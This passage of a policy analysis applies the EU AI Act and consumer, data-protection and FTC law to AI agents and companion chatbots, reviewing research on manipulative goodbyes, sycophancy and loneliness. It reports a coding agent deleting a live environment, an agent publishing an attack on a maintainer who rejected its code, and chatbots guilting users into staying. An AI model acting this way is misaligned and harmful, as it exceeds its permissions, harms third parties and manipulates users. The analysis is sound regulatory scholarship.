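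Article 15 may be easier to fix than this criticism implies, because it does not prescribe particular metrics. A provider could declare how often its agent breaks a rule, picks the wrong tool or exceeds a budget, as well as how often it finishes the task. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls for the harmonised standards to specify how the accuracy, consistency and robustness requirements apply to open-ended tasks. Nannini and colleagues report that one of the standards covers accuracy and robustness and another covers human oversight, but both were still confidential working drafts in early 2026.

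### Three agents that nobody stopped in time

Three of the best-known agent failures happened before the high-risk duties applied, and probably none of the agents would have counted as high-risk anyway.

In Anthropic's vending-machine trials of 2025, Claude sold metal cubes at a loss. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when somebody told it that it was a computer program. At the Wall Street Journal, it ordered live fish. In its report on the first trial, Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and suitable business tools.

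Running a shop is not a listed high-risk use, so the AI Act would require little beyond telling customers that they are dealing with AI. Of the stricter duties for high-risk systems, the most relevant would have been Article 15's requirement of resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people, since customers talked the agent into giving discounts. Having a human approve every sale would have been impractical for a machine that sells drinks, but a minimum price in the payment software would have prevented the losses on the cubes.

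Accounts conflict about the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter said engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. They said it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

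Amazon blamed user error in configuring access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". Gardhouse and Oueslati describe the event as a "regional outage", which is too broad if Amazon's account is correct.

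The two versions are compatible on the point that matters most for regulation. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything, and an agent with excessive permissions could have done so because a person had configured those permissions badly. A stop button would have helped little once the environment was gone. Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems, among other measures, and such review is a form of human oversight. Article 14 probably would not have required this review, because coding agents are not generally high-risk. EU cybersecurity law is more relevant, and Bristows notes that it can apply when an agent has autonomous access to essential infrastructure.

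The third case involved OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run their own agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Willison (2026) describes the change as a response to a request for a minor performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh.

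*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has verified the statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The main forensic evidence, from an earlier Shamblog post, is that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore probably doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point.

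Article 14 would not have covered this case either. Contributing to open-source software is not a high-risk use, and a hobbyist running a personal experiment may not count as a deployer. A transparency label would have added nothing, since Shambaugh already knew the author was an agent. Matplotlib's own rule kept the unreviewed code out of the library but had no effect on what the agent published elsewhere.

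### Alternatives to approving every step

Singapore has published official guidance on how much human involvement an agent needs. Its digital ministry launched the framework in January 2026 and, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance and not a statute. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, and distinguishes four levels of involvement:

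| Level | What the human does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a large payment |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the actions afterwards |

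IMDA treats an agent's autonomy separately from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot corrupt the records, however much autonomy it has. Nannini and colleagues likewise want such limits enforced outside the AI model, where the agent's reasoning cannot override them. According to Amazon, correct permissions would have prevented the Kiro incident.

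The objection to narrow permissions is that they make an agent less useful. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, and IMDA notes that these agents can take any action a person could take with those tools. Limits also protect only what the person who sets them cares about. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun ran it on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data safe, but gave it accounts it could use to publish anything about other people.

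Another proposal is to reserve human approval for serious or irreversible acts. IMDA recommends such checkpoints, and Bristows proposes a similar system in which routine actions run automatically, more significant ones go to a named approver, and the most serious need sign-off or are blocked. This would reduce the 1,200 approvals to a manageable number. But somebody has to decide in advance which acts are irreversible, and the answer often depends on context. A blog post can be deleted in seconds, but people may already have read it. Small acts can also add up. Each of the vending machine's discounts was trivial, so a checkpoint for large payments would have let nearly all of them through.

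Automatic monitoring can catch some of these patterns, for example by pausing an agent when its total losses pass a limit. But as in the calculation above, people see only what the software flags, and its designers have to anticipate what to look for. IMDA also recommends monitoring the human approvers, including how often they override the agent and how long they take to respond. Someone who accepts every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because a very good agent and a very inattentive reviewer would both produce one. An employer could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a request that the reviewer ought to refuse.

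Finally, a company can make an agent's authority revocable, for example by giving it credentials that expire unless a person renews them, so that a forgotten agent stops by default. But revocation cannot undo what the agent has already done, and cutting off access halfway through a task may itself cause harm, such as leaving an order paid for but not recorded. Revocation also requires someone willing to use it. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after it published the attack.

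## How companion chatbots influence and harm users: the evidence

The case for special rules on companion chatbots depends partly on how the chatbots affect their users, who are usually the only people overseeing them. Researchers have run several large experiments on these effects since 2024, but they have measured loneliness, attachment and time spent far more often than serious harm.

### Five design features

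Companion chatbots have names and faces, tell jokes, describe feelings and claim experiences they cannot have had. One research chatbot paused before replying and displayed "Jessie is writing…", according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the experiments. Such human-like cues encourage people to treat software as they would a person, so they may confide in it more, trust its advice or feel rude about leaving.

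Memory lets a chatbot ask how yesterday's job interview went. This may make users feel known, but memory also makes an app harder to abandon, because a rival app would have no information about them. Users can also lose a companion they regard as a particular individual. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recount in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

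Chatbots also often agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate flattering answers highly. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may hear only that the sister was wrong, and then be less inclined to phone her.

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty, pleading with them to stay or hinting that there is more to say. The user has already decided to leave, so these messages work only by changing or delaying that decision.

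Finally, many companies charge users for intimacy. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. If romantic conversation costs extra, a lonely user may feel that they are paying to keep a relationship, which is harder to give up than a film subscription. This is an inference from the companies' incentives, since the main experiments have not varied what users pay.

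### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues audited six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies, 200 from each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the average across all six was 31%.

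Flourish was also the only app that sold no premium add-ons, but one app is too few to establish that the business model causes these tactics. Chai had both add-ons and advertising, yet its rate was the lowest of the five. The audit also does not show whether developers wrote the tactics into their apps or the models learned them in training.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 1,161 US adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

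| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

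The paper's headline 14-fold increase in engagement is an increase in the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people chatting for about 80 extra seconds. It is also unsurprising that people ask what the "one more thing" is when a chatbot mentions it.

In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, people who received the hint stayed longer than those who received a neutral farewell. They were more curious, but both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, so enjoyment does not explain the difference. It made no difference whether they had talked for five minutes or fifteen, so the tactic works without an established relationship.

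Competition between apps seems unlikely to remove this tactic. The hint was the most effective at keeping people and, unlike clingy or aggressive replies, did not make them want to quit.

These experiments were limited to paid adults who had just started using the chatbot, and the researchers made all of them say goodbye. In three chatbot datasets, people used a farewell phrase in only about 12% to 23% of conversations, though they did so in more than half of the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood, sleep or loneliness afterwards, and did not test teenagers.

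### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known longer study is a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All 981 participants used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its questions in advance and paid participants $100.

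The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text chatbots did, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised abstract, published by the MIT Media Lab, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more, however, had consistently worse outcomes.

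That last finding does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers randomised the type of conversation but let participants decide how much to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might talk to ChatGPT for hours and see fewer friends without either causing the other.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not detect an effect shared by all nine versions. Each combination of mode and topic had only about 109 people, so the null result does not rule out small differences between versions.

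### Trials that compared chatbots with ordinary life

Newer trials include the missing comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the trial had 12,365 participants, and those assigned to the conversations generally found them pleasant.

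This is probably the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can make the average adult lonelier, but the effects may be small. The researchers' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) called for a sample large enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves. Participants also reported their own compliance, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

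It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the AI, because the instructions told people to discuss their feelings and concerns every day, and the control group had no similar task. A daily diary might have had the same effect. The plan itself lists rumination (going over problems without resolving them) as a possible cause.

A smaller Canadian trial did include a diary. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a diary. The chatbot eased negative moods, but it did no better than the diary on loneliness, which fell only among students who texted a person. For these students, the chatbot seems to have been a poor substitute for company but not an obvious cause of harm.

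Chatbots may also displace human contact even when people don't use them as companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10), and a difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16). People who took the longer break also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT.

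About 84% of these participants used AI mostly for productivity. If the result holds up, some of the social harm comes from ordinary assistants, and rules that cover only companion chatbots would not address it. However, participants knew they had given something up and may have made an effort to see friends.

### Warmth, memory and agreement

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) isolates a design feature better than any of these trials. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have emotions, shared things about itself and showed interest in the user, while the least was formal and distant. The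 researchers had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions increased attachment. On 0-to-100 scales, their users felt about 10 points better understood than users of the cold versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their reliance on the chatbot rose by about 3 points. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest ones.

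Users' enjoyment declined while their attachment grew. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also became sadder about parting, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

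The 6-point higher sadness score matters mainly because the researchers changed only the model's manner, so its manner must have caused the difference. A difference of that size is far from addiction, and some attachment is normal in any relationship. The researchers also estimate that the typical general-purpose model released in 2025 was already on the warm side of their scale.

The same trial tested memory by giving some participants a model with access to their earlier chats and others a model without it. Access made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model. Four weeks of short, assigned conversations may be too little time for a shared history to matter, so the result is only weak evidence that memory is harmless.

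The most direct evidence on the effects of agreeable chatbots comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to an agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured only what people intended to do after a short exchange, and some may have later apologised anyway.

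### Evidence that companions help

De Freitas, who led the research on goodbyes, also led research that provides some of the best evidence of benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked every day for a week to a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly. Their loneliness fell after each session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower than in a control group. The abstract of the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Feeling heard seems to explain much of the effect.

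Loneliness fell in the control group too, possibly because the daily check-ins felt supportive. The researchers also analysed only the people who completed all seven days, who may have been those who liked the chatbot most. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes them as claiming only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", over a day and a week.

This is compatible with the French results. Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening, even if a month of such evenings means they see friends less often. The balance may differ for people who rarely see friends anyway. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The pilot had no comparison group, so this is weak evidence, but a housebound widow could easily respond differently from a first-year student surrounded by potential friends.

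Companion chatbots may also help users in a crisis. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. A regulator that takes users' reports of harm seriously should give these reports of benefit the same weight.

### How many people use AI companions

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a 2026 Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had human friends.

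Other surveys give broadly similar figures for adults. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults who go online use AI in significant emotional or social ways. The French research institute CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 in France had an AI friend, lover or source of psychological support.

These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Kirk and colleagues' UK sample, a third of people had sought company or emotional support from AI at least once in the previous year, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The daily users are presumably at greatest risk of dependence. Most people had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and few had used a product designed for companionship.

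In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. This could mean that AI friends make people lonely, that lonely people look for AI friends, or that something else, such as moving to a new town, leads to both. Surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Studies that follow the same people over time provide slightly stronger evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over twelve months. Hedrih (2026) reports that loneliness predicted later chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted later loneliness, so each may increase the other. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), companionship use among Character.AI users predicted lower well-being about a year later. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the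 second survey, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that. Even if everyone had completed it, worsening depression could explain both the heavier use and the lower well-being.

### Delusions, self-harm and suicide

The most useful company figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

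The figures show how often people in distress talk to ChatGPT, which is reason enough to require it to respond well, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Such rare conditions are also hard to measure accurately. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up most of the 0.07%. The shares could also be quite different on a companion app, because ChatGPT's users mainly want help with tasks.

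De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that a small percentage of companion app users disclose mental health crises and that the chatbots often respond inadequately or even harmfully. This is evidence of a product defect, but it does not measure how many users were injured.

Much of the public concern comes from individual cases, including deaths that have led families to sue. Such cases can show how harm might happen, for example when chat logs record a chatbot encouraging a delusion over several weeks. They cannot establish how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. That would also require the number of users and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot.

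Suppose an app has 10 million users who resemble the US population, where about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. About 1,400 of the users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. Many would have mentioned their despair to the chatbot, and some of those conversations would look terrible if published. If the app caused 100 deaths and prevented 200, the public would hear only about the deaths it caused. From case reports alone, researchers could not tell whether this had happened or the app had caused 300 deaths and prevented none. They would need to link companies' usage records to health data and compare users with similar people who do not use the app.

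### What a regulator could infer

Experiments with US adults provide good support for a rule against chatbot messages that pressure or tempt people to stay after they say goodbye. These messages prolong conversations that people have tried to end, without making them more enjoyable. A regulator could object to that as interference with a user's choice, as it might with a subscription that is hard to cancel. Present evidence does not show that the messages cause loneliness or addiction.

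The case for restricting human-like behaviour is weaker. A warm, self-disclosing style increases attachment in UK adults, but attachment is not in itself harmful. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, so a ban on only the most extreme behaviour would still allow it. There is some evidence that chatbots harm users' other relationships by agreeing with users too readily, but it covers only what users said they intended to do. There is no comparable evidence that memory or paid intimacy causes harm, mostly because they have hardly been tested.

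The evidence for limiting daily use is largely correlational. The French trial better supports action against companies that advertise personal conversations with AI as a remedy for loneliness, because participants became lonelier on average. A company with a product for isolated older people might still be able to justify such a claim with its own trial.

The evidence is thinnest for children, whom legislators most want to protect. The main trials recruited adults or university students, and ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign depressed fourteen-year-olds to spend months using a chatbot that sends pleading messages when they try to leave. A regulator could instead require companies to remove a feature for a random group of young users and report whether they sleep more, see more friends or mention self-harm less often. Until that happens, rules for minors will have to rely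 on adult data, case reports and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

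## Laws against manipulation, and why companion chatbots are hard to bring under them

Experiments have found that some companion chatbots reply to goodbyes in ways that keep people talking. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the law that might most directly prohibit such replies. It bans certain AI practices whatever the system's risk class, and authorities can fine a company that breaches it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU consumer and data protection laws require less proof of harm than Article 5 does, but legislators mostly wrote them to address other wrongs, such as misleading sales and the misuse of personal data.

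### The elements of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits particular vulnerabilities. Both have applied since February 2025.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
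| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort it materially | The same |
| Decision-making | The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so they decide differently | No such requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to the person, someone else or a group has occurred or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to the person or someone else has occurred or is reasonably likely |

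According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, an authority must establish every element and a plausible causal link from the method through the changed behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators already rely on them. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same cumulative conditions in nearly the same words.

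The first draft of the EU AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without that change, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) could hardly apply to a chatbot's messages, which the user can read in full.

The European Commission gives mixed signals about how strictly to apply the bans. It wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but to take "a comprehensive approach to protection" when assessing harm.

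### A plea at goodnight

A 35-year-old man who lives alone talks to a companion app in bed. When he types "goodnight" at eleven, the chatbot replies that it feels abandoned whenever he leaves, and he stays for another hour. This happens every night for six months, about 180 hours in total. He becomes tired, sees his friends less and eventually develops depression.

The conduct is easy to prove because the company has put the app on the market. The ban, unlike the high-risk rules, does not depend on the app's intended purpose, so it would make no difference if the company had sold the app as a general assistant.

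The technique is also fairly easy to prove, since the chat log contains 180 pleas. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. The ban also covers manipulation that a system learned in training, so nobody at the company needs to have written the plea. The company could argue that the behaviour was "merely incidental" and that it had taken suitable precautions. That defence might work for a single odd message but is hard to believe after six months. The plea might also count as deceptive, although the company would reply that its user knows software does not feel abandoned.

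Distortion of behaviour is harder to prove. The log records that the man stayed, but not whether he would have stayed anyway because he was enjoying the conversation. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues help only a little, because their pleading reply kept people for less than a minute on average, far short of an hour. The company could find out by replacing the plea with "sleep well" for a random half of its users. If those who still received the plea stayed 50 minutes longer on average, there would be little doubt that the plea was keeping people in the conversation.

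The European Commission considers it enough that a technique is capable of distorting behaviour, so an authority does not have to reconstruct every conversation. The Commission normally judges this capability by the technique's likely effect on an average member of the affected group. Where the manipulation is highly personalised, as it may be with a chatbot that stores details of its user's fears, an authority can instead examine the effect on a specific person.

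Whether the man's decision-making is impaired depends more on interpretation than on evidence. He knows it is late and that he will be tired tomorrow, so in one sense his decision is informed. But the Commission also expects an informed person to understand how the system may affect their behaviour, which few users do. It also says the ban can protect people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. A court would have to decide whether guilt late at night "substantially" reduces someone's ability to choose, as the Commission requires. The argument that it does is probably stronger after months of attachment than on the first evening.

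The last element, significant harm, is the most difficult to apply. One late night does not qualify, but the European Commission tells authorities to consider cumulative effects, and says that even brief and reversible effects can matter if they occur frequently. The law therefore allows an authority to consider the combined effect of six months of lost sleep. The Commission also gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially causes suicidal behaviour.

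It is hard to attribute the depression to the app, because depression can itself cause sleeplessness and withdrawal from friends, and either could lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in the user's personal life.

Even very good data might not show whether the plea harmed a particular user. Suppose 10,000 users receive the plea and 10,000 similar users receive a neutral farewell, and after six months 300 people in the first group and 250 in the second have developed depression. The best estimate is that the plea caused 50 cases, but nobody can identify which ones. For each of the 300, there is roughly a five-in-six chance that they would have become depressed anyway, so a claim for compensation by any one of them would probably fail.

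A regulator does not need to identify the 50, but it must show that harm was "reasonably likely". The added risk is only 0.5% for a single user, but it means about 5,000 additional cases for an app with a million users. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but it does not explain how to judge likelihood when a small risk applies to a very large group. Whether Article 5 covers the goodnight plea may therefore depend on whether an authority assesses the likelihood of harm to a single user or across all the app's users.

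Companies will find it hard to predict the answer from the guidelines. The Commission gives a human-like companion as one example of a system outside the ban, because it increases user engagement but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. This companion may have the same design as the dependency-inducing app in the earlier example, so a company can tell which it has built only by measuring the effects on its users.

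### Children and lonely adults

If the user were fourteen, the authority could use Article 5(1)(b), which is easier to apply because it does not require proof of impaired decision-making. The European Commission also accepts that harm tolerable for adults may be significant for children, and it recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty. Its examples include a system that simulates human emotional responses and fosters "unhealthy emotional attachment" in children. The authority would still need a plausible causal link, and research on companion chatbots has mostly involved adults, so less is known about their effects on children.

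Loneliness does not make the 35-year-old vulnerable under Article 5(1)(b). The Commission reasons that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone may feel lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Long-term depression could qualify as a disability, but if it began only after months of pleas, the app cannot have exploited it at the start.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

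The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, but an authority must show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. Unfair practices include aggressive practices, such as exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer.

Under the directive, a trader may never tell consumers that its job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A chatbot that says it will be lonely makes a similar emotional appeal, but that appeal is not on the list of banned practices, so the authority would have to apply the general test. The goodnight plea fits that test reasonably well if staying online counts as a transactional decision. That condition is easiest to argue when the app charges for messages or shows advertisements, because the company then earns money directly from the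 extra hour.

The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair the decisions of the average consumer, who is by legal definition reasonably well informed and observant. The standard may therefore cover somebody who feels sorry for software. The European Commission cites the ruling in its guidelines, but there seems to be no leading case yet on a companion chatbot's messages. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar ban on manipulative interfaces, but it covers only online platforms, and an app for private conversations with a chatbot usually is not one.

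UK law has much the same structure. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive practices and lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Act's rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The CMA says a business is responsible for its AI agent's conduct towards customers, just as it would be for an employee's.

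This works well for a sales or customer service agent. If the agent tells a customer that a faulty kettle cannot be returned, the CMA needs to prove that the statement was misleading and likely to affect the customer's decision, but it does not need to explain why the model produced it. A companion chatbot's plea contains no checkable statement about the customer's rights, and its link to a purchase is weaker. The CMA opened its first cases under the new powers in November 2025, and they concerned online pricing and sales pressure at eight companies.

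### The US Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. The FTC could easily make that case against a company that advertised its chatbot as a proven remedy for loneliness without evidence. It would be harder to show that a chatbot deceives a reasonable adult by saying it misses them.

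To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. That makes its test a better fit than the AI Act's wording for the 50 extra cases of depression, or even for widespread loss of sleep. But the FTC also wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The company would also argue that its users could have put down the phone, and the FTC would need evidence that attachment made this unrealistic for many of them.

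In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for and monitor harm, particularly to children. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

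At this stage such orders may be more useful than a lawsuit, because a company that has tested different goodbye messages on its users has the evidence on causation that regulators lack.

### The Replika fine

Data protection law has produced the clearest penalty against a companion chatbot company so far. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no age checks, even though the company said minors could not use the app.

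The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had changed anyone's behaviour or made anyone ill. This made the case much easier than one under Article 5, but it also limits what the fine can achieve. A company can document a legal basis, rewrite its privacy notice and check its users' ages without stopping its chatbot from pleading with them.

A regulator could use the GDPR more ambitiously. The regulation requires companies to process personal data fairly, and using someone's confided fears to keep them awake seems unfair. Companies also usually need explicit consent to process data about health or sex life, which companion chats often contain. But these arguments cover only pleas that draw on personal data, and the chatbot in the goodnight example could send everyone the same sentence.

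### The Digital Fairness Act and bans on named features

The EU could avoid many of these problems of proof by banning specific designs. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and allow the Commission to investigate some EU-wide infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

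Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders from running online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would add a blacklist of deceptive designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft also treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so the extra hour in the goodnight example would clearly count as one.

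The proposal also broadens vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recently widowed user would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not, but the proposal allows the argument that it does, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not.

It is less certain that a sentence written by a language model is part of an "online interface". Rules on manipulative interfaces developed around buttons, menus and countdown clocks, which look the same to every inspector. A chatbot can phrase a plea to stay in thousands of ways, and a ban on appeals to guilt would miss the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, which kept people in the conversation longest in the experiments. The draft also prohibits conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules, which could cover some reworded pleas. Parliament and the Council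 could resolve the doubt about interfaces by stating that conversational output counts as part of one.

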